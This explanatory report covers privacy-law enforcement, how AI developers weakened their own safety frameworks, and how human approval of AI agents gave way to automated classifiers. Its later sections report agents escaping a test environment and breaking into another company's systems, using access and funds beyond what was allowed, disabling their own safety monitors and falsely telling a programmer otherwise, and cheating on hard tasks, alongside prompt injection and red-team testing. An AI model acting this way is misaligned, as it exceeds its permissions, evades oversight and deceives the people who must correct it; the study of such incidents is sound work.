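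Many sites that must obey the Global Privacy Control signal don't appear to. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025), Hausladen, Wang and colleagues examined sites that showed signs of selling data and kept a readable record of each visitor's choice. In December 2023, 44% of these sites correctly recorded the signal as an opt-out everywhere they kept such a record. The figure was 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April.

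Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, repeated this kind of test from California in late 2025 and found that about 47% of sites with such records registered the opt-out. Whether the opt-out was sent through the browser signal, a consent banner or the industry's own record format, 57–64% of sites then loaded fewer tracking pixels, but only 5–7% stopped loading them. In the ordinary crawl, 82.7% of advertising companies never received a record of the visitor's choice.

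These results don't prove that every such site broke the law, because companies may keep sending data to contractors who promise not to use it for themselves, and those contracts are private. The reduction in pixels is uncertain because the researchers made only one ordinary crawl for comparison, and pages can load different advertisements on each visit. Still, a legal duty has produced some change, compared with very little from a polite request.

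California has been enforcing the duty more often. In 2022 it fined the cosmetics chain Sephora $1.2 million for ignoring the signal (Pixel Envy, *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*). In October 2026 the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million and add an opt-out to its app (California Attorney General, *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview*, 2026). The state privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, fined Hertz $1.55 million after accusing it of failing to process opt-out signals (*Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). The same day, the regulator ordered the clothing company Filson to stop selling device data to advertising companies until Filson could certify that it was complying.

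From 1 January 2027, every browser in California must offer an opt-out signal, as Mahoney explains in *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026). The governor had vetoed a similar bill a year before signing this one, according to EPIC's *California Enacts Privacy Law Allowing Residents to Protect Their Personal Data Online* (2025). The act doesn't require browsers to turn the signal on by default. If most people keep the default setting, as DoubleClick's Dwight Merriman predicted they would with cookies in 1997, most Californians will still send no signal.

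### Consent banners under European law

European law has the opposite default, requiring sites to get consent before they store or read cookies that aren't strictly necessary. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has set a strict standard for that consent, which silence and pre-ticked boxes don't meet.

The law requires sites to get consent before setting tracking cookies, but Aziz and Wilson summarise studies in which 40–92% of sites, depending on the sample, set them before the visitor had agreed. Some kept setting them after the visitor refused. Many sites buy their consent banners from specialist companies, and researchers found that some of these tools recorded consent that visitors had not given. Two studies found advertisers claiming a "legitimate interest" in the data to get around refusals on more than 70% of the sites examined. After pressure from regulators,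 the industry closed that loophole in its own standard.

Where sites did ask for consent, the banner's design strongly affected the answer. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) used software to show 40 people different banners as they browsed. Moving the refusal button off the first screen raised consent by 22–23 percentage points. Only 11.8% of the British sites they examined met what they considered the law's minimum requirements. Popular sites have since largely dropped accept-only banners, which had led to large fines.

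If moving a button changes the consent rate by more than 20 points, that rate is poor evidence of what people want. But EU privacy law still seems to have reduced tracking for people who click nothing. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), Yu, Yin and Zimmeck opened the same 525 popular sites from ten countries. Visits from Germany and Spain led to 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than visits from outside the EU. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports an average of 4.2 connections per site in Germany and 11.7 in California. In a smaller test on 36 of the sites, ignoring the banner instead of accepting cut connections by 48.5% in Germany but by 21.1% in California.

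This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a site can break the rules by setting one cookie too early and still contact half as many trackers as it does elsewhere. The count doesn't include data that sites pass on from their own servers, so the true reduction may be smaller.

Yu and colleagues think enforcement explains why opt-in laws reduce tracking more in some countries than in others. EU regulators had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion in total, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. South Korea also requires opt-in consent but enforces it less, and 75.9% of its popular sites contacted at least one tracker. The explanation is plausible, but the only two countries with strong enforcement in the study share the same EU laws, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the laws' wording.

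The benefit also stays mostly in Europe, because companies often comply only where they have to. Of the 525 sites, 28% showed a banner in all ten countries, and many of the others showed one only to European visitors.

### Lawsuits, fines, bans and press reports

The cases of pixels, facial recognition and dark patterns allow a rough comparison of the forces that act on one company or agency at a time.

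| Counter-force | Speed | Cost to the firm | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports | Days or weeks. Meta removed the NameTag code within 48 hours | Usually small, unless a lawsuit or investigation follows | Weak. Meta was still exploring the feature a month later |
| Private lawsuits | Years. Facebook's Illinois case took nearly six | Potentially billions of dollars | Strong while the law stands, but legislators can narrow it |
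| Regulators' fines | Years. Amazon settled 27 months after the FTC sued | From about $1 million in California to $2.5 billion for Amazon, including refunds | Depends on whether anyone checks afterwards |
| Bans | Slow to pass, quick to apply | Loss of the whole use | Mixed. San Francisco kept its ban, New Orleans did not |

Private lawsuits threaten large companies most because the cost grows with the number of people affected. Flo's users are seeking up to about $8 billion from Meta. California's privacy act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches, so a company that ignores opt-out signals mainly risks enforcement by the state.

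The likelihood of a penalty matters as much as its size. Suppose a company earns $100,000 a year by ignoring the signal, and the fine would be $1.5 million. If the chance of being fined each year is 1%, the expected annual cost is $15,000, and a company that cared only about money would keep ignoring the signal. Stopping would make financial sense only if the chance exceeded about 7%. California's regulators announce several fines a year, while in a single crawl researchers can find hundreds of sites that don't register the signal.

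Press reports often come before the slower forces, as they did with Flo. An article alone does little financial harm to a company that keeps its customers, which may be why exposure worked fastest on products that nobody was paying for yet.

### How companies absorb a rule

A company can follow a rule on paper without changing much of what it does. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happens in *Working Law* (2016), a study of American employment discrimination law.

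1. Congress banned discrimination but didn't spell out what an employer had to do to comply.
2. Employers created policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices to show that they were trying.
3. Lawyers and personnel managers recommended these arrangements to other employers, until every respectable company had them.
4. Judges began to treat the arrangements as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

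The employers ended up helping to decide what the law required of them, which Edelman called legal endogeneity. She called the arrangements symbolic structures. Many of the managers who set them up believed in what they were doing.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman found the same process in privacy law. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), he describes technology companies where staff complete privacy assessments, training and audits while the products collect data much as before. Vendors sell software that produces the necessary records. Vague legal duties, such as building privacy into a design, make this easier because a completed form can be accepted as evidence that the duty was met.

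A cookie banner can offer a way to refuse tracking without stopping it. *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reports that California's regulator tested the website of Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, and found that its "Decline All" button triggered a Meta pixel. Anyone who had checked only whether the site offered a way to refuse would have passed it. Polaris settled for $910,986.

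But paperwork sometimes constrains a company. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), interviewed privacy officers in five countries and found that some had influence over product decisions, particularly in Germany and the United States. Vague law could even help these officers when regulators were active, because executives found the risks hard to predict and so had a reason to listen. The officers were describing their own influence, so they may have overstated it.

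Stronger evidence comes from employment, where outcomes are easier to count. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for the result did more, and also made the other programmes work better.

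It is therefore useful to distinguish paperwork that records an effort from paperwork that assigns responsibility for an outcome or measures it. CalPrivacy seems to be trying to get the second kind from Hertz. The company must list its tracking technologies, test every quarter whether opting out works on different browsers and devices, and include the number of opt-outs from browser signals in its published figures. An outsider could check some of this by visiting the site, but couldn't check a training certificate that way.

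### When each counter-force worked

Gatekeepers had the most effect when the practice had to pass through their product and depended on its default settings. They had less effect once companies could move the tracking to their own servers, and their restrictions lasted only as long as their business interests and competition law allowed.

Browser privacy signals changed how websites behaved when a law made the signals binding and somebody tested whether sites complied. Consent rules reduced tracking where doing nothing counted as a refusal and regulators fined companies regularly. These rules were weakest where the company seeking consent also designed the consent prompt.

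Lawsuits worked when the law set damages per person, the court let people sue together, and an expert could reconstruct what the company had collected. Fines changed practices more reliably when paired with an order requiring a measurable result. Whether bans worked depended on whether outsiders could detect the forbidden use and whether a neighbouring agency could supply it instead. Press reports alone were enough when the company they named could drop the practice without losing income. When the practice already earned money, press reports mattered mainly because they gave lawyers and regulators a case to bring.

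## What has happened to AI developers' safety commitments

Legislators and regulators wrote most of the rules that web trackers had to adapt to, but AI developers wrote many of their own safety rules. They published these in policies called safety frameworks, which state what safeguards a company will apply once its models reach certain capabilities. A company that writes its own rules can also reinterpret or replace them. This section is therefore about whether a norm that restrains companies survives, whereas the earlier cases were about whether a practice that people objected to would spread.

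### Four norms and where companies promised them

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The commitments apply to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains four norms that outsiders can check separately.

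| Norm | What the companies promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | To assess severe risks before deploying a model | Each company chooses its tests and decides whether to involve outside testers |
| Publish the results | To report models' capabilities and limitations, and how the company is keeping its commitments | A company may withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive |
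| Apply safeguards at set capability levels | To define thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how safeguards will keep risk below them | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| Pause if safeguards are missing | Not to develop or deploy a model if nothing can keep its risk below the thresholds | The company itself judges the remaining risk |

Another clause allows a company's approach to "evolve", as long as the company explains the change publicly. This clause applies to the promise to pause, so a company can drop that promise, publish its reasons, and argue that it is still keeping the Seoul commitments.

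According to the UK government, the companies had to publish their frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months.

Since then, some companies have weakened these norms by breaking a rule as written, some by interpreting a rule so that it didn't apply, and some by rewriting a rule.

### Breach: xAI's honesty threshold

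xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes what happened next on behalf of the Midas Project, a group that tracks such promises and criticises companies for breaking them.

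The August framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks themselves, as coding models often do.

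In Gallagher's account, xAI relied on the model's purpose rather than an exemption in the framework, so this looks like a breach. It was easy to spot because the limit and the score were both numbers. The limit was lenient, since a model could lie in almost half the tests and still pass. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%.

### Narrow reading: OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law by leaving out a safeguard required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

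The dispute concerns a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lists risks in one column and safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. The column adds no further condition. But the risk column describes models that could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

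OpenAI said it had intended this condition to apply to the safeguard too. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the company called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. OpenAI had no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy, so it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the safeguard.

This reading is possible because the heading of the safeguards column calls them "risk-specific". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary written when the framework came out and before anyone had a stake in the answer, also listed the misalignment safeguards as only "probably" a consequence of High cybersecurity capability. Still, the plain wording favours the critics, because the column that states the requirement contains no exception.

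The system card raises a bigger problem for OpenAI than the wording does. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. But for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to act, while admitting that it had no robust test and was relying on substitutes. American government testers reported in the same document that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. That doesn't prove the model could have worked alone, but it makes the lack of a proper test harder to excuse. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would not have been adequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue.

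Google faced a similar complaint about publishing test results. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

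### Rewriting: Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise to pause. The company committed to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which does not include that commitment.

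The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter safety standards are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
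- Anthropic has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained the risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gives that situation as its main reason for the change. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

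Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but they often didn't. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

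Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the rule also created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other answer could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But two weeks before it rewrote the policy, the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

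Karnofsky's point is a good argument against letting a company judge whether its own models have crossed a costly threshold. It doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop its promise to pause, because Anthropic could have asked somebody else to make the judgement. The argument about competitors is more persuasive, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the company withdrew its promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

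Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change. It followed its amendment procedure and explained itself in public, which is more than NASA did when its limits for O-ring damage shifted. It could instead have kept the promise on paper while defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would never have to pause. But people valued the promise because it was supposed to hold when pausing became expensive. A company that can withdraw it at that point has promised much less than it seemed to.

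Anthropic had made smaller changes of this kind before. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and its next policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company disclosed both changes and gave a sensible reason for the longer interval, that rushing makes tests worse. Someone who compared its conduct only with the latest version of its policy would still have missed them.

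OpenAI has rewritten its rules too. It once said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing even one that posed a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar model, Fortune (2025) reported. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the new framework commits the company to very little. Their argument is plausible partly because OpenAI's leaders can reject the safeguards that an internal safety group recommends under the framework.

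### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Less than six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI paused some of its training. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's framework also has a "Critical" level, at which the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in a later *Fortune* article that several safety experts thought the models had reached that level. OpenAI didn't answer when she asked whether they had.

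On 7 August OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, along with many other tasks involving Astra. But some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security, so whether this counted as halting development depends on how one reads the framework.

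OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework just as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The timing resembles Anthropic's, but OpenAI also accepted new burdens. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If the system raises its most serious kind of alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

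In a second halt, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. By November it was running frontier training without live internet access and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had also begun to introduce safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says such documentation should be required before a frontier training run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

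These pauses weaken the claim that a leading developer can't stop alone, but they lasted weeks, and Anthropic's old promise might have required months. They also followed security failures, so they don't show that OpenAI would pause because of a test result alone. OpenAI's rivals did not join in. When OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of November, OpenAI was making much the same argument as Anthropic. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI called for developers to agree on shared limits because a company that holds back alone can lose ground.

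### Outside testing and published results

Outside testing has become stronger since 2024. Before the Seoul summit, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release, but three had reportedly not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In 2026 OpenAI gave both the British and American institutes early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. The British testers found a general way around its cybersecurity safeguards in about ten hours. OpenAI published this result, but it also released the model.

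Anthropic's new policy requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also requires an outside review of the report if a model could greatly accelerate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

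In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing material left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR's judgement doesn't bind Anthropic, whose chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision about risk.

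The best-known measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. These scores aren't directly comparable. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 companies submitted reports on their own practices. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The index also covers subjects such as training data, so the fall does not necessarily mean that developers published fewer safety tests.

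### What the new laws leave to the companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. The European Union's AI Act has required frontier developers to adopt such a framework since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out similar duties for companies that sign it.

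These laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties, but Gallagher points out that developers still write their own standards and judge whether they have met them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described California's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", since a company may change its plan as long as it doesn't break it or lie about it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

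One argument for flexibility is that the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards, as Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks. Gallagher accepts this but wants an independent body to write the standards, as happens with accounting rules.

Companies can also choose which promises to put in documents the law covers. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most serious dangers and deal with legal duties elsewhere. That is a reasonable way to organise documents, but it leaves the more detailed promises in the document that the law may not enforce.

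OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53 by ignoring its Preparedness Framework. It published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and EU law, and said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers released models, but it covers models used only internally in just some cases. Both the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and the Hugging Face break-in concerned what models do inside the company. A regulator who checked only the legal documents could find full compliance while the stricter promises weakened, much as employers' complaint procedures could satisfy judges without reducing discrimination.

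### How the US government intervened in June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could control AI model releases without a safety law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concluded that the system amounted to licensing in practice.

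Losing its best models for nearly three weeks threatens a company far more than a $1 million fine does. This makes the government a strong outside enforcer, but not necessarily of the companies' safety commitments. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangement, so outsiders could not tell what tests a model had to pass. The government could also block a release for reasons unrelated to safety, or approve a model that fails its developer's own tests.

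### The case record for publishing test results

For a norm at risk, the six questions have to be reversed: do companies follow it without deciding to each time, would outsiders notice if they stopped, who relies on it, was it in place before it became a burden to follow, who can punish a lapse, and do companies return to it after a lapse?

1. Default: fairly strong. OpenAI published a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of release, and Anthropic's policy sets a schedule for risk reports. But a company still decides whether an update is big enough to need new results, as Google did with Deep Think.

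2. Visibility: high if a report is missing, but low if a company leaves out a test or a finding. METR learned about weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring only because it saw unpublished material.

3. Dependence: watchdogs, government testers and outside reviewers all use the results. Publishing costs much less than pausing, but it gives critics evidence, as OpenAI's system card did.

4. Timing: companies promised this in 2024, before state laws made their frameworks enforceable.

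5. Enforcement: moderate on paper. California can fine a company for breaking its framework or misleading the public. In February 2026 its attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating OpenAI.

6. Retreat: partial. Google published documentation for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update, and none of the companies in these disputes announced that it would stop publishing results.

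### The case record for pausing

1. Default: weak. Training continues unless somebody stops it. OpenAI's rule on unresolved alerts reverses this for individual training runs and tests, but not for a whole programme.

2. Visibility: very low. The public learned of OpenAI's pauses because OpenAI announced them. If a company privately decided that a model had crossed a threshold and carried on, outsiders would probably not find out.

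3. Dependence: it works against the norm. Developers, their investors and their customers lose when training stops, while the people whom a pause might protect are scattered and have no contract to enforce.

4. Timing: Anthropic made its promise in 2023, well before its models approached the higher thresholds. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, when it was finding it harder to show that they remained below them.

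5. Enforcement: weak. SB 53 can hold a company to a pause only if the company has put one in the framework that the law covers. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw models in June 2026, but it did so after their release, when the training was already finished.

6. Retreat: Anthropic replaced its general promise with a narrower one that depends on its competitors. OpenAI paused in August and again in September, resumed within about two weeks each time, and is revising the framework that defines when it must stop.

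## How permissions and human checks on AI agents are loosened

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code, sending email or buying things, with limited supervision. The norm is that a person approves each consequential action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, recommends "human approval for consequential actions" even when OpenAI's own software is monitoring the agent.

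### From a prompt to a default

The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When Anthropic launched an automatic mode in March 2026, the agent asked by default before every file change and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This check weakened in four steps, most of which had begun before the launch.

1. Prompts became frequent. Developers could face dozens or hundreds of them a day.
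2. Users approved almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of accepted prompts at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%.
3. Users turned the prompts off. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands through without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.
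4. Anthropic changed the default. From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans ran in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) reproduces an earlier Anthropic study, which found that people let the agent run without manual approval more often as they gained experience. Anthropic interpreted this as growing trust, but as with cookies, people's choice of setting doesn't show their reason for it. The change could also be due to fatigue, or the more cautious users may have left.

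If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

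The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People are probably more careful with their own files. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. These plans appear less often than requests to approve a command, and they concern things users have opinions on, so people may still be useful reviewers if they get fewer and better questions.

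### What replaced the person

In auto mode, software decides which actions go ahead. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without approval. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that checks whether the user authorised the action. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower step then reasons about them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't sway its decision. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

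In the tester study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the person had approved. The person stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so requiring this kind of human approval as well would have added almost no protection.

The classifier did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It is a clear improvement for someone who had already turned off all checks. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest rules that users had written for themselves.

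Evidence from real use agrees with the tester study but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also gains from the switch to auto mode. It reports that business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more finished code changes.

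### Rehberger's argument

Months before these changes, in December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had argued that the AI industry was repeating NASA's mistake. Willison quotes the main passages of the essay. Rehberger's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A language model's output is unreliable. The model may not follow its instructions, particularly if an attacker has hidden other instructions in something it reads, which is called prompt injection.
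2. Companies nevertheless let that output trigger consequential actions.
3. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax their checks or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".
4. They end up confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

The last step is the strongest, and it applies more to attacks than to accidents. A long record is some evidence about accidents. If an agent takes 10,000 similar actions without a serious accident, the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, although an agent that takes 200 actions a day could still cause one about every 17 days. Attackers choose when to strike, and they may wait until agents control something worth stealing, so a year without attacks before that point is weak evidence about the year after it.

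Testing a product with deliberate attacks gives better evidence of its safety than a clean record does. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The ten attempts at a scenario are not independent, so it is safer to count 72 trials than 720. With no successes in 72 trials, the success rate for new scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as about 4%. Rehberger's criticism therefore applies more to companies that rely on a clean record than to companies that pay people to attack their product, though a test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of.

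Willison wondered whether anyone would care before a disaster made headlines. There were many headlines in 2026, but most were about agents that exceeded their instructions with no attacker involved.

### The incidents of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. In its written reasoning, the agent raised the question of permission, then settled it by calling the funds "effectively abandoned".

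These cases happened in training and testing, where too many agents run for staff to supervise each action. No user was there to click "approve", so the check that failed was monitoring. Part of that monitoring was automated. An AI model graded the hospital data task and did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong, and grades can shape what later models do. Besides cutting off live internet access, OpenAI says it has improved its grading and extended monitoring to all such runs.

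Agents then weakened the monitoring too. On 3 October, an OpenAI agent repairing a testing system switched off security alerts after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code and told the programmer it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, and had no satisfying explanation. If software replaces human approval, the agent must not be able to change that software. Anthropic's classifier has a rule against disabling logs for this reason, but the classifier is also a model and can fail to enforce it.

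Other developers had similar trouble. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies largely blamed minor operational mistakes that gave agents online access, and tasks so hard that the agents cheated. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, which is a good reason not to treat the count of 19 as a measure of one trend. The count also depends on who publishes. Of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's own safety reports and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. That difference probably reflects how much each company discloses more than whose agents behave worst.

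### The Medicare breach

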